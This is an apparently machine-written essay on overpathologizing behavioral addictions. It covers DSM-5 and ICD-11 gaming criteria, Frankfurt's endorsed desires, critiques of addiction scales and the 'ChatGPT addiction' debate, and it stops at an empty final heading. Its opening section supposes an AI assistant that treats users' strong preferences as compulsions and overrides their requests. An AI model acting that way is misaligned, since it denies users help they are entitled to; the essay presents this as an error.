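# Overpathologizing everyday behavior and mistaking strong preferences for compulsions

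## Strong preferences, compulsions and addiction labels

Overpathologizing means treating behavior within the normal range as a sign of mental disorder. Psychiatrists and psychologists often argue about it in connection with behavioral addictions, the proposed or recognized disorders in which a person pursues an activity, not a drug, with impaired control and serious harm. Gambling is the settled case, but researchers have since described heavy gaming, exercise, phone use and many other ordinary activities in the same terms. Critics reply that much of this work mistakes strong interest for addiction. The dispute also matters for AI assistants, because an assistant designed to serve what its users want on reflection may discount some of their requests as cravings. If it mistakes strong or unusual preferences for cravings, it will work against the people who hold them.

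### Two players with the same log

Ana and Ben, two fictional players, each spend 35 hours a week on the same online game, and their session logs match hour for hour. Ana has arranged her life around tournament play and is glad she did. Ben deletes the game every week and then reinstalls it. The logs record only playing sessions, so they don't show the deletions.

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask an assistant for help to play more, perhaps with a weekly schedule that frees another five hours, and the assistant sees only their logs. It then has no basis for treating them differently. If it helps both, it helps Ben do more of something he tries to quit every week. If it steers both away from the game, it overrides Ana's current request on the ground that she does not really want what she asks for. Choosing at random would not prevent these mistakes, and neither would better reasoning about the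 logs, because the difference between the players is not in them. The assistant needs other information, and the obvious way to get some is to ask the user.

Researchers have nonetheless used hours as a marker of disorder. The 2019 review *Current diagnostic procedures and interventions for Gaming Disorders* lists many studies that included playing time in their diagnostic criteria, with cut-offs from 14 to 40 hours a week. Ana and Ben would both meet a 14-hour cut-off, neither would meet a 40-hour one, and no cut-off in between would separate them.

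Clinicians learn more because they collect more than hours. *Gaming disorder* (Hadinata, Saunders and Stephens, 2026), a guide for Australian general practitioners, recommends a diary in which the patient records gaming alongside sleep, study and other activities. Its worked example is a law student who plays for more than 60 hours in a week. The student's diary also records missed lectures, a fight in a tutorial, up to 24 cans of beer in a day and an excuse made to avoid a date, and these entries are more revealing than the hours. Ana's diary might show the same hours as Ben's but no problems like these.

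### Strength of desire and loss of control

In everyday speech, people confuse strong preferences, compulsions, cravings and habits. A strong preference is a desire that reliably outweighs others because the person highly values what they want, and it leaves their control intact. A compulsion is a desire or urge that moves a person to act with seriously reduced control. The term is narrower in obsessive-compulsive disorder, where it means a repetitive act, such as checking a lock, that the person feels driven to perform. A craving is an intense felt urge that usually passes, and people often crave a cigarette without smoking it. A habit is behavior that repetition has tied to a cue, so that the cue triggers it with little thought. Someone who opens a game every evening when they sit down at their desk may only mildly want to play, and can usually stop if they find a reason to, perhaps with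 a few slips.

The strength of a desire and a person's control over acting on it can vary separately. A parent's desire to keep a child safe is extremely strong, but nobody considers it a loss of control. Many nail-biters have little desire to bite their nails, yet find it very hard to stop. The difference is easier to see when a person's reasons change. Ana would skip a tournament for her sister's wedding. Ben decides to spend Thursday on an exam but plays all day anyway. In a week with no wedding and no exam, the two behave alike, so even a complete record of an ordinary week can fail to show whether someone has lost control. Control also comes in degrees, and "seriously reduced" has no agreed cut-off.

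The World Health Organization (WHO) had to distinguish strong desire from compulsion when it rewrote its diagnostic rules on sexual behavior. The tenth edition of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) included "excessive sexual drive" without specific diagnostic requirements, so a complaint of wanting too much sex was nearly enough for a diagnosis. *Emerging experience with selected new categories in the ICD-11* (Reed, First and colleagues, 2022) describes its replacement in the eleventh edition, compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, whose central feature is a persistent failure to control sexual impulses. Under the new requirements, clinicians should not give the label to people with a high sex drive whose control is unimpaired. One sign that can count towards the diagnosis is continuing the behavior despite getting little or no satisfaction from it.

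The American experience supports the same conclusion. Researchers proposed a "hypersexual disorder" for the fifth edition of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM-5), and their description emphasized the frequency and intensity of sexual fantasies, urges and acts. Critics objected, among other things, that this treated a high sex drive as a disease, and the proposal failed.

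### Endorsed and disowned desires

Ana and Ben also differ in what they think of their own desire to play. The standard terms for this come from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to play tonight. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as wishing one did not want to play. Frankfurt distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. He imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. So an endorsed desire is one that the person, on reflection, wants both to have and to act on. A disowned desire is one that the person has but, on reflection, wishes not to act on.

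Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he sides with the desire to abstain but cannot resist his desire for the drug. The willing addict has the same physical addiction but is delighted with it, and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. He endorses the desire he acts on, but it would move him even if he didn't.

So people can endorse a desire and still lack control over it. An example in *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) suggests that they can also act on a desire they don't endorse without losing control. Brown describes a lawyer who entered the profession to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that desire. Nothing in the story implies that she has lost control of herself, since she could resign.

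Ana says she endorses her desire, and Ben seems to disown his, but neither fact settles whether they are in control. Ana might be a willing addict, and philosophers disagree about how far her gladness counts against that. Ben's deletions are good evidence that he is fighting the desire, but a person who sincerely changed his mind every few days would make the same deletions, and it would then be hard to say which of his two opinions is the reflective one.

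### What DSM-5 and ICD-11 recognize

The two manuals recognize few behavioral addictions. The American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 recognizes only gambling disorder, which it includes in the chapter on substance-related and addictive disorders. The stated reason was evidence that gambling activates reward systems similar to those that drugs activate and produces some comparable symptoms. Internet gaming disorder is listed separately, among conditions that need further research, and remains there in the current text revision, DSM-5-TR. According to an association fact sheet from 2013, when DSM-5 was published, the proposed criteria cover only internet gaming, not general internet use, online gambling or social media.

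Papers sometimes present internet gaming disorder as an established diagnosis, although it is a research proposal. *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan*, for example, does this by quoting the rationale about reward systems and placing the disorder in the same chapter as gambling disorder.

WHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024) lists two disorders due to addictive behaviours, gambling disorder and gaming disorder, followed by residual codes for "other specified" and "unspecified" cases. Clinicians can use the residual codes for an unlisted behavior, but the codes do not define a shopping or phone addiction. Compulsive sexual behaviour disorder is classified as an impulse control disorder. According to Reed and colleagues, WHO thought the evidence for an addiction model was too weak,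 and it declines to use the term "sex addiction".

For gaming disorder, the ICD-11 requirements that Hadinata and colleagues reprint begin with three features, all of which must be present:

1. impaired control over gaming, for example over when it starts, how often and how long it goes on, and when it stops;
2. increasing priority for gaming, to the point where it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities;
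3. continued or escalating play despite negative consequences, such as family conflict, poor results at school or damage to health.

The pattern must also last for an extended period, normally about 12 months, though a clinician may accept a shorter one in severe cases. It must cause significant distress or impairment, and it must not be better explained by another mental disorder, such as a manic episode, or caused by a drug or medication. Cravings, growing playing time and failed attempts to cut down often accompany the disorder but are not necessary for the diagnosis. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) points out that frequent play without the required features is not enough.

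Ana plausibly has the second feature, since gaming takes precedence in her life. But by her own account she lacks the first, and nothing suggests the third, so she does not qualify. Ben's weekly relapse is evidence of impaired control, but if he keeps his job, his health and his friends, he may not qualify either. A person can have a compulsion, as defined above, without having a diagnosable disorder.

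The wording of the last requirement matters for someone like Ben. In the January 2026 version of ICD-11, as reproduced in *6C51 Gaming disorder* on Find-A-Code, a commercial site for medical codes, the general entry requires "marked distress or significant impairment". The subentry for mainly online gaming in the same version, also on Find-A-Code, mentions only significant impairment, as do WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A player who functions well but is miserable about his relapses could meet the requirement under the first wording but would fail it under the second. The three main features are the same in all these texts. WHO most likely revised the requirement in one place and has not updated the others. Its announcement of 16 February, *ICD-11 2026 Release* (2026), mentions refined clinical content only in general terms.

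ICD-11 also has a category, separate from its disorders, in which hours of play can count. Find-A-Code's *QE22 Hazardous gaming* describes hazardous gaming as a pattern that appreciably raises the risk of harm to the player or to others, and the risk may come simply from the time spent gaming. A doctor worried about Ana's back and sleep could use this category without calling her addicted.

The DSM-5 proposal instead lists nine signs: preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance (needing more play for the same effect), failed attempts at control, loss of other interests, continued play despite problems, deceiving others, playing to escape a bad mood, and the loss or endangering of a relationship, job or education. A diagnosis requires any five, plus significant distress or impairment caused by the gaming. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* (2026) reports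 the criticism that two patients with the diagnosis may therefore have little in common. Two people with five signs each may indeed share only one. Of the 512 possible combinations of nine signs, 256 contain five or more, and 93 of those do not include failed attempts at control. These counts don't measure how many real players show each combination, but they do show that the proposal, unlike ICD-11, does not require any particular sign of lost control. A devoted player like Ana might show five signs, and then only the requirement of distress or impairment would prevent a diagnosis.

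The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (January 2026) announced five papers on how the manual might change. The papers are proposals, and internet gaming disorder remains a condition for further study. Researchers still disagree about whether there should be a gaming diagnosis at all.

### Two errors and the trade between them

An assistant that sorts its users' desires can go wrong in two ways. A false positive, in this setting, is an endorsed preference that the assistant classifies as a compulsion: it treats Ana as though she were Ben. A false negative is a compulsion that it classifies as an endorsed preference, as when it cheerfully builds Ben a longer gaming schedule. (The willing addict and the reluctant lawyer fit neither definition neatly, which is a warning that the two boxes do not hold everybody.)

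Suppose that the assistant turns its evidence about each user into a score S, higher for stronger signs of compulsion, and overrides the user when S exceeds a threshold t. The two error rates are then

- false-positive rate = P(S > t, given an endorsed preference)
- false-negative rate = P(S ≤ t, given a compulsion)

Raising t never increases the first and never decreases the second. Lowering t does the reverse. If some people with endorsed preferences score higher than some people with compulsions, no threshold removes both errors. Ana and Ben have the same score when the assistant uses only the logs, so moving the threshold only changes which of them it gets wrong.

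The strictness of diagnostic criteria can greatly affect how many people qualify for a diagnosis. *Predictive power of the DSM-5 criteria for internet use disorder* cites a study of high-risk Korean adolescents in which 32.4% met the DSM-5 criteria and 6.4% met those of ICD-11. About four in five of the adolescents who met the DSM-5 criteria were false positives if the ICD-11 result was correct, or real cases that ICD-11 missed if the DSM-5 result was correct. The truth could also lie somewhere in between, and finding out would require an independent way of knowing who had the disorder.

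Unlike a stricter threshold, better evidence can reduce both false positives and missed cases. Musetti and colleagues think that ICD-11 may have achieved this to some extent compared with DSM-5, partly because it leaves out deception and escapism. Both are common among highly engaged players without an addiction, so they do little to distinguish those players from addicted ones. Musetti and colleagues also concede that the narrower criteria may cause clinicians to miss real problems.

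A compulsion label can also become outdated. Musetti and colleagues cite a study by Hong and colleagues in which 60.4% of the participants diagnosed with gaming disorder had a different diagnostic result a year later, and loss of control was among the least stable criteria. Many of those participants had mild cases, which may explain some of these changes. Even so, if an assistant correctly labeled Ben's gaming a compulsion one January and kept the label, by the next January it could be overriding a preference he endorsed.

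## How everyday activities come to be measured as addictions

Researchers usually measure behavioral addictions with a short questionnaire. People rate a few statements about an activity, the researchers add up the ratings, and anyone above a cut-off counts as addicted or at risk. Psychologists have made such questionnaires for exercise, work, study, dancing, shopping, tanning, YouTube and being in love, none of which DSM-5 or ICD-11 lists as an addiction.

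Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues (2015), in *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?*, argued that the usual way of making questionnaires for behavioral addictions could yield an unlimited list of new ones. They studied behavioral addiction themselves and did not reject the idea, but they worried that papers on implausible addictions would lead people to dismiss the whole field.

### From enthusiasm to diagnosis in three steps

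Flayelle, Schimmenti and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Recycling Substance-Use Disorder Criteria to Diagnose Behavioral Addictions*, a chapter that Billieux co-wrote, set out the method they object to:

1. A researcher notices that some people do an activity a great deal and seem to show a symptom or two of addiction, and assumes from the outset that the activity can be an addiction.
2. The researcher writes a questionnaire by taking the criteria for substance-use disorders and putting the activity in place of the drug.
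3. The researcher surveys a sample, usually once, and checks whether high scorers also have the known risk factors for drug addiction. If they do, the researcher usually concludes that the activity needs clinical attention.

Critics call it the confirmatory approach when researchers look for an addiction they have already assumed exists. *Methodological issues in behavioral addictions' research*, a 2025 position paper by Loscalzo and Giannini, gives the example of Argentine tango. The researchers who proposed a tango addiction interviewed dancers to verify that they were addicted. Loscalzo and Giannini would have preferred an open assessment, which might have found a different problem or none. A keen dancer who goes out five nights a week and feels low when the season ends can answer yes to quite a few questions about addiction.

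Loscalzo and Giannini also question a case report on fortune-telling. A 45-year-old woman went to a clinic for addictive disorders and said that she was addicted to clairvoyance. The clinicians considered obsessive-compulsive disorder and two anxiety disorders, then concluded that she had a fortune-telling addiction. Loscalzo and Giannini grant that this may be correct, but they suspect that the clinicians never seriously considered the other diagnoses.

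The Bergen Study Addiction Scale consists of the seven items of a work addiction scale, with the words about work replaced by words about study. The tolerance item is about studying for longer than intended. A student who cannot stop would agree with it, but so would a student who got absorbed in a chapter. The salience item, about thinking of ways to free up more time for study, has the same weakness, since students who have neglected their courses think about that too.

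Other criteria also change meaning when researchers apply them to activities instead of drugs. Flayelle and colleagues mention one researcher who counted the need for better computer equipment as tolerance to the internet, and another who counted replacing a working phone with a newer model as tolerance to phones. The work scale's relapse item is about ignoring other people's requests to work less. But relapse means stopping and then starting again, as Ben does every week, so a person who has never tried to stop cannot relapse. Withdrawal in drug users depends on how quickly the body clears the substance. Someone who stops gaming has no substance to clear, so researchers usually look for irritability or restlessness, which most people feel to some degree when they have to stop doing something they enjoy.

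### Why the procedure rarely fails

Billieux and colleagues argued that a scale made from addiction criteria will correlate with the risk factors for drug addiction almost regardless of the activity it covers. Checking a new scale against those risk factors is therefore a weak test of whether it measures an addiction.

A simple calculation with invented numbers makes the problem clearer. Suppose that a scale has six items with equal variance, and that one of them is about doing the activity to relieve a bad mood. Suppose also that answers to this item simply track how distressed people are, and that the other five items have nothing to do with distress. The correlation between the total score and distress is then

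r = 1 / √(1 + V)

where V is the variance of the sum of the other five items, divided by the variance of a single item. If those five items are unrelated to one another, V is 5 and r is about 0.41. If they move together perfectly, V is 25 and r is about 0.20. A survey of a few hundred people can detect either value. The activity could be gardening, and nobody in the sample need be addicted to it.

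In one of several published commentaries on the critique, Kardefelt-Winther (2015) raised the same doubt about the field as a whole. He suggested that the evidence of similarities between behavioral and drug addictions may partly reflect methods biased towards finding them.

Researchers may also keep proposing that an activity can be addictive after disappointing results. In the Italian version of the study addiction scale, the items for tolerance and salience fitted poorly with the rest. Researchers later found problems with the same two items in other countries and suggested dropping them. Dropping poorly fitting items is standard good practice in questionnaire design, but it doesn't test the assumption that study can be an addiction.

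The procedure can hardly fail to find an addiction, but it does sometimes give a negative result. Deleuze, Nuyens and colleagues (2017), in *Established risk factors for addiction fail to discriminate*, compared healthy gamers with gamers who met the DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder, and found that the usual risk factors did not separate the two groups. Loscalzo and Giannini also cite a study of people who play Star Wars card and miniature games, some of whom scored below the cut-off even though they called themselves addicted and reported that the hobby impaired their lives.

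Tanning is a harder case for the critics. In *The evolution of the 'components model of addiction'*, Griffiths (2019) defended the tanning addiction scale he had helped to develop, pointing out that the study had over 23,500 participants, that it followed years of interviews and surveys, and that excessive tanning causes many cases of skin cancer. The sample size does not help much, because a large sample gives a precise estimate of a correlation without explaining it. The earlier research is a better defense, since it means that tanning addiction did not start with a questionnaire. Skin cancer shows that tanning is dangerous, but some people may know the danger and still prefer the tan. To call them addicted, a researcher would have to show that they have trouble stopping.

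A more basic problem with some scales is that few people in the sample do much of the activity. Flayelle and colleagues describe a scale for addiction to mukbang, broadcasts in which a host eats large amounts of food while talking with viewers. Of the participants, 43.2% did not watch daily and 41.9% watched for less than an hour a day, leaving about 15% who watched for an hour or more.

### An addiction to friends

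In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) applied the whole procedure to spending time with friends offline, which nobody regards as a disease. Their paper is satire, but the data are real and they registered their methods in advance.

Researchers took items from four published scales of Facebook and social media use and replaced the references to social media with "spending time with friends". They made further changes to some items, particularly those that came with a different response format. The resulting questionnaire had 37 statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover, for example, often thinking back to times with friends, seeing friends instead of sleeping, and becoming irritable when one can't see them.

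The researchers recruited students through 11 British universities, and 807 people completed the first round. Their average age was 28, and 640 were women. The researchers wanted at least 320 people to answer again four weeks later, enough to detect a correlation of 0.20, but got 313 usable pairs of answers.

The questionnaire did well by the usual standards, and a less satirical paper could have presented the results as validation. The items formed three groups, which the researchers named social rumination, life disruption and affective reactions. Scores on these were stable over the four weeks, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.86. People with higher scores spent more time with friends and took more health, financial and ethical risks. Extraverts scored higher on rumination and disruption, and neurotic people scored higher on rumination and affective reactions.

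The researchers had planned to treat friend addiction as a single dimension if that fit the data, but it did not. They instead adopted the three groups, which met most of their criteria for a good fit, and reported the change openly. Researchers who believed in friend addiction could have made the same change and continued their work.

Satchell and colleagues used a scoring rule from the social media literature to decide who was addicted. A rating of 3 or higher counted as a sign of addiction, although 3 meant "neither agree nor disagree". The liberal version of the rule required such ratings on at least 19 of the 37 items, and 558 people (69%) qualified. The strict version required them on all 37 items, and only 5 people (0.62%) qualified.

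On average, participants gave a rating of 3 or higher to about 22 items, three more than the liberal cut-off required. Most of these items were probably not about harm, because the average rating was 2.37 for life disruption, on the disagreeing side of the scale, and 3.34 for social rumination. The rumination group contained 20 items, so a person could meet the cut-off just by thinking fondly and often about friends.

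The strict result doesn't estimate anything either, although it looks more sensible. A rule that requires every item gets harder to meet with each item researchers add, so the 0.62% depends on the length of the questionnaire. A person with no opinion on any of the 37 statements would count as an addict under both versions.

In their satire, Satchell and colleagues obtained a reliable scale, a plausible set of correlations and a high count of "addicts" for friendship, which makes it very hard to treat such results as evidence of a disorder. Research on social media addiction therefore needs more, such as signs that users have lost control or suffered serious harm. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026), a study of data from a large international survey of school-aged children, likewise questions whether a single total score can separate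 pathological from recreational use.

Some people may still have a compulsion to use social media, even if the scales are bad. Ben would score high on a bad gaming scale, but he would also still be deleting the game every week. The comparison with friendship is also imprecise. Satchell and colleagues note that studies of social media have classed up to 34% of some samples as addicted. That is about half of their own figure, but changes in response format make the two difficult to compare. The same words may also mean different things in the two settings. Most people who see friends when they are lonely feel better for it, but a study of friendship can't show whether scrolling works as well.

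### Griffiths's case for six components

Mark Griffiths, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University, devised the model behind many of these scales. Griffiths (2005), in *The Biopsychosocial Approach to Addiction*, defined addiction by six components:

- **Salience:** the activity becomes the most important one in the person's life and dominates their thinking, feelings and behavior.
- **Mood modification:** the person gets a "high" from it, or a feeling of escape or numbness.
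- **Tolerance:** the person needs more of it to get the same effect.
- **Withdrawal:** the person feels unwell, mentally or physically, after stopping or suddenly cutting down.
- **Conflict:** the activity causes trouble with other people, with work or education, or within the person, who may want to cut down and find that they can't.
- **Relapse:** the person keeps going back to the old pattern, sometimes after years of control.

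Griffiths requires all six components to be present before he calls a behavior an addiction. He asks whether someone who feels no ill effects on stopping is addicted, and whether an activity that conflicts with nothing else in a person's life can be an addiction. His rule of thumb is that healthy enthusiasms add to life and addictions take away from it. He does not want to diagnose people like Ana, and he says he can't think of any researcher in the field who would confuse high involvement with addiction.

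Griffiths also has evidence that some of the components can occur without a drug. In one of his experiments, the heart rates of both regular and occasional slot machine players rose by about 22 beats a minute during play. Afterwards, the regular players' heart rates began to fall at once, while those of the occasional players hardly changed. Griffiths took this as a sign of tolerance, since the regular players would have to play faster or more often to stay excited, but familiarity with the machines might also explain it. He also cites a study in which at least 65% of pathological gamblers had a physical symptom such as insomnia or headaches during withdrawal, and they reported more physical effects than a comparison group dependent on drugs. This is a fair reply to the claim that withdrawal needs a substance, but the evidence comes from gambling, the one behavioral addiction that both sides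 accept, and doesn't establish the same effects for study or dancing.

Griffiths himself thinks that many of the scales measure his components of addiction badly. For example, he defines salience as a preoccupation with cravings and worsening social behavior, but a typical item may only be about thinking of the activity a lot. He thinks critics who call salience or tolerance peripheral to addiction are objecting to badly worded items.

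The scoring rules also depart from Griffiths's model. Satchell and colleagues quote guidance from the makers of the Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale, which has one item for each of the six components. Under the makers' liberal rule, a person who scores 3 or above on any four items counts as addicted. Ana could easily count as addicted if that rule were adapted to gaming. The game comes first in her life, it lifts her mood, and she plays more than she used to. If she is also irritable in a week without it, she has four components but no conflict or relapse, so she would not be addicted under Griffiths's own rule.

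His best defense preserves the definition but undermines much of the research. If addiction requires six harmful components, surveys that count neutral answers to four loosely worded items do not measure how common it is. Griffiths, Demetrovics and Atroszko (2018) come close to saying so in *Ten myths about work addiction*. They report Norwegian estimates that 7.3% to 8.3% of people are addicted to work, but warn that researchers use ad hoc cut-offs and that nobody has clinically validated the available measures.

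In that paper, Griffiths and colleagues also respond to a thought experiment in which Billieux and colleagues invented a person with a "research addiction" to show how easily one could create a new diagnosis. They reply that nobody needs a new one, just as nobody distinguishes vodka addicts from gin addicts. In their view, if the invented researcher works compulsively, neglects everything else and comes to serious harm, the person is addicted to work. This is a sensible limit on new labels, but Griffiths has not always kept to it. In 2019 he listed scales based on his model for 14 behaviors, with separate ones for social media, Facebook and YouTube.

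Griffiths also defends the confirmatory approach by name. He argues that every addiction has its peculiarities, so researchers who define addictions by their differences will always find a reason to say that a behavior is not an addiction. Without shared criteria, he says, the word would have little use. He is right that the critics need to say what would persuade them. But shared criteria only help to identify cases that resemble drug addiction, and two conditions can look alike and have different causes. A recent review, *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, supports Griffiths's general strategy and treats six behaviors, from gaming to exercise, within a common approach. The review acknowledges that the field lacks rigorous studies that follow people over time to see whether the problem persists and impairs them.

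### Explanations other than addiction

In another commentary, Blaszczynski (2015) asked researchers to try simpler explanations before proposing a new disorder. A person may do something to excess because of their circumstances, depression or general impulsiveness. He wrote that taking existing criteria, changing the words and looking for correlations falls far short of the accepted standards for classifying disorders.

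Flayelle and colleagues retell the case of a young woman whose uncontrolled phone use harmed her work and relationships. On a symptom checklist, she appeared addicted to her phone. A closer assessment found that she was repeatedly trying to reach her boyfriend because she became acutely distressed and wanted reassurance. Treatment for phone addiction would have focused on the phone and on preventing relapse, but she was more likely to benefit from therapy for her dependence on the relationship. She did have a problem with control, but clinicians who diagnosed phone addiction would have misidentified what she felt compelled to do.

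This argument has limits, since psychiatrists still diagnose alcoholism in people who drink because they are depressed. Griffiths raises this objection to later proposals to rule out addiction whenever a person is coping with another problem. Blaszczynski's advice is easier to defend if it means researchers should consider other causes first, without assuming that one cause excludes another.

Van der Linden (2015) considered broader social causes, including weak social ties, exclusion, poverty, unemployment and a highly individualistic culture. He thinks the disease model marginalizes these causes. He also wanted researchers to ask why loss of self-control historically became so important in explanations of addiction. Griffiths is less opposed to this view than the dispute might suggest. In 2005 he cited research showing that many American soldiers took drugs in Vietnam and that most of them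 stopped without treatment after going home. An account of their addiction that ignored the war would have left out most of what mattered. An account of someone who starts playing games all day after losing a job could be similarly incomplete if it ignored the job loss.

Dropping the addiction model does not by itself prevent overpathologizing. Loscalzo and Giannini reject "study addiction" but propose "studyholism", which they regard as closer to obsessive-compulsive disorder. An editorial by Loscalzo, Giannini and Rice (*Obsessive-Compulsive Related Disorders*, 2022) cites the psychiatrist Vladan Starcevic's warning that researchers had earlier been just as eager to put repetitive behaviors on an obsessive-compulsive spectrum. Loscalzo and Giannini do try to separate studyholics from students who are simply engaged in their work. In their position paper, they also ask researchers not to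 start from any fixed hypothesis, addiction or otherwise, and not to introduce a new disorder where an existing diagnosis would do, a standard that studyholism should also have to meet.

### The dispute over "ChatGPT addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) make the same argument about chatbots in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*. They counted at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modeled on the criteria for substance-use disorders. They compare the worry about chatbot addiction to earlier moral panics about new technology. They say heavy chatbot use should not be called addictive without convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and functional impairment, and they found no robust evidence of this kind. They fear the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of tools that many people find useful.

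Other writers take the danger more seriously. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) likened the chatbot business to a drug pusher who gives out free samples at a schoolyard, since the companies profit later from engagement. This gives the companies a motive to make chatbots hard to stop using, which is a reason to look for harm but does not establish whether users have lost control.

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) agree that researchers should avoid overpathologizing, but add that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms people. To supply the missing evidence, they analyzed 334 Reddit entries in which users described addictive chatbot use. They found three types: escapist roleplay, attachment to a chatbot as a companion, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people keep pursuing information. Users reported symptoms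 including conflict and relapse. The researchers attribute the attraction to the "AI Genie" phenomenon, their term for the ability to get exactly what one wants with very little effort.

This work partly does what the critics asked. Flayelle and colleagues wanted researchers to begin with people's own accounts of an activity before writing any scale, and accounts of relapse are much closer to evidence of impaired control than a count of hours is. But Shen and colleagues found their material by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". They also looked for posts that fitted existing definitions of behavioral addiction when choosing forums and search terms, so it is unsurprising that the symptoms resemble Griffiths's components. The entries are self-reports, with no clinical assessment to confirm them. They make it likely that some people struggle to control their chatbot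 use, but they don't show how many do, or what share of heavy users who never post about addiction have any problem.

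## Signs that separate heavy engagement from addiction

Conflict and relapse are better evidence of addiction than preoccupation (thinking about an activity a lot) and tolerance, which healthy enthusiasts also show. Researchers call the first two core criteria and the other two peripheral criteria. The psychologist John Charlton drew this distinction in a 2002 study of computer users, and he and Ian Danforth applied it to online game players in 2007. Some Reddit users who wrote about chatbots described conflict and relapse.

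### Core and peripheral criteria

Charlton started from Iain Brown's list of addiction criteria, which Griffiths also adapted for his six components. Charlton used factor analysis, which groups questionnaire items whose answers rise and fall together. As Moge and Romano (2020) recount in *Contextualising video game engagement and addiction in mental health*, he found a clear addiction factor made up of four criteria: conflict, withdrawal, relapse and behavioral salience, meaning that one activity crowds out others. Thinking about computers a lot, wanting more and more time with them and getting a buzz from them went with high engagement, which suggests that the criteria don't all measure the same thing. Charlton and Danforth found much the same division among players of Asheron's Call, an online role-playing game.

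The table shows how the six components appear in the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale and why a person without a problem might agree with each item.

| Sign | Usual class | What the item is about | How a person without a problem might agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Peripheral | Thinking about social media a lot or planning how to use it | They run a club's account |
| Tolerance | Peripheral | Feeling an urge to use it more and more | They have just found a group they like |
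| Mood modification | Disputed | Using it to forget personal problems | They had a bad week and watched funny videos |
| Withdrawal | Core | Feeling restless or troubled when they can't use it | They were cut off from friends on a trip |
| Conflict | Core | Using it so much that work or studies suffer | They blame it for one poor exam result |
| Relapse | Core | Trying to cut down and failing | They made a half-hearted New Year's resolution |

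Researchers disagree about mood modification because it covers two different experiences. Charlton and Danforth treated the high people get from an activity as peripheral to addiction, but recent researchers often treat using the activity to escape a bad mood as a core sign.

Counting only core signs can greatly reduce the number of people who qualify as addicted. Imagine 1,000 devoted gamers who have no problem. All of them think about the game a lot, play more than they used to and feel better when they play. Suppose that each one also has a 10% chance of agreeing with the withdrawal item, and the same chance for conflict and for relapse, and that these chances are independent. Under the liberal rule for the Bergen Facebook scale, any four of the six signs are enough, so one core sign would make a devoted gamer an addict. The expected number of false positives is

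1,000 × (1 − 0.9³) = 271

A researcher who ignored the peripheral signs and required all three core signs would expect to flag only one of the devoted gamers. But this strict rule also misses people who are addicted. Suppose that addicted gamers show all the peripheral signs and have an 80% chance of agreeing with each core item. The liberal rule would identify 99% of them, and the strict rule only 51%. Requiring two of the three core signs would identify 90% of them and flag 28 of the devoted gamers, which is a much better compromise with these invented numbers.

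### The 2025 test of two social media scales

*Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) tested the distinction on the two most popular scales for problematic social media use, the Bergen scale and the nine-item Social Media Disorder Scale, which follows the DSM-5 proposal for gaming. The answers came from 2,761 students at 16 schools and colleges in Valencia and Madrid, whose average age was just under 15. The students also answered questions about depression, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction and self-esteem.

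The researchers compared a model in which all the items measure one thing with two models that separate core from peripheral signs. The best model for both scales had salience and tolerance in one group and everything else, including mood modification, in the other. It clearly improved the fit for the Bergen scale, where a standard measure of misfit fell from 0.077 to 0.041, meeting the researchers' target of below 0.06. For the Social Media Disorder Scale, the same measure fell only from 0.082 to 0.077, so even the best model did not fit especially well.

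The core signs of addiction were associated with more depression, anxiety and loneliness, and with lower life satisfaction and self-esteem. Salience and tolerance showed the opposite pattern on every measure. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues therefore recommend removing salience and tolerance from addiction assessments and calling them indicators of engagement.

It would be a mistake to conclude that teenagers who think about social media a lot are happier than other teenagers. The researchers put both groups of signs into the same model, so the result for salience and tolerance compares students with the same level of core signs. In a simplified version with a single outcome, the coefficient for peripheral signs is

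β = (r_PD − r_PC × r_CD) / (1 − r_PC²)

where r_PD is the correlation between peripheral signs and depression, r_PC the correlation between peripheral and core signs, and r_CD the correlation between core signs and depression. If these were 0.25, 0.80 and 0.40, β would be about −0.19. Preoccupied students would then be slightly more depressed than average, and less depressed only in comparison with students who had equally strong core signs. With correlations like these, preoccupation would be weak evidence of trouble for someone who knew nothing else about a student. Someone who already knew whether the student had tried and failed to cut down should not count it as a further bad sign.

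Other studies have mixed results. Moge and Romano found that adult gamers' addiction and engagement scores differed clearly in how they related to depression, anxiety and stress, although the study had only 135 participants. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues mention an earlier study of Facebook use in which core and peripheral signs had similar associations with stress and anxiety. They also mention an analysis of the Social Media Disorder Scale that grouped relapse and withdrawal with salience and tolerance as signs of heavy involvement. *Factor structure, reliability and criterion-related validity of the English version* (Fino, Humphries and colleagues, 2022) reports that a single factor closely fitted the six items of a scale for problematic series watching. However, the study did not test a two-factor alternative and fitted the model to only 166 students.

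The Spanish study measured the peripheral signs with only two items, and no clinician assessed the students. Depression and loneliness are signs that something is wrong, but a student can be lonely for many reasons and still have full control over their phone use.

### Time spent and loss of control

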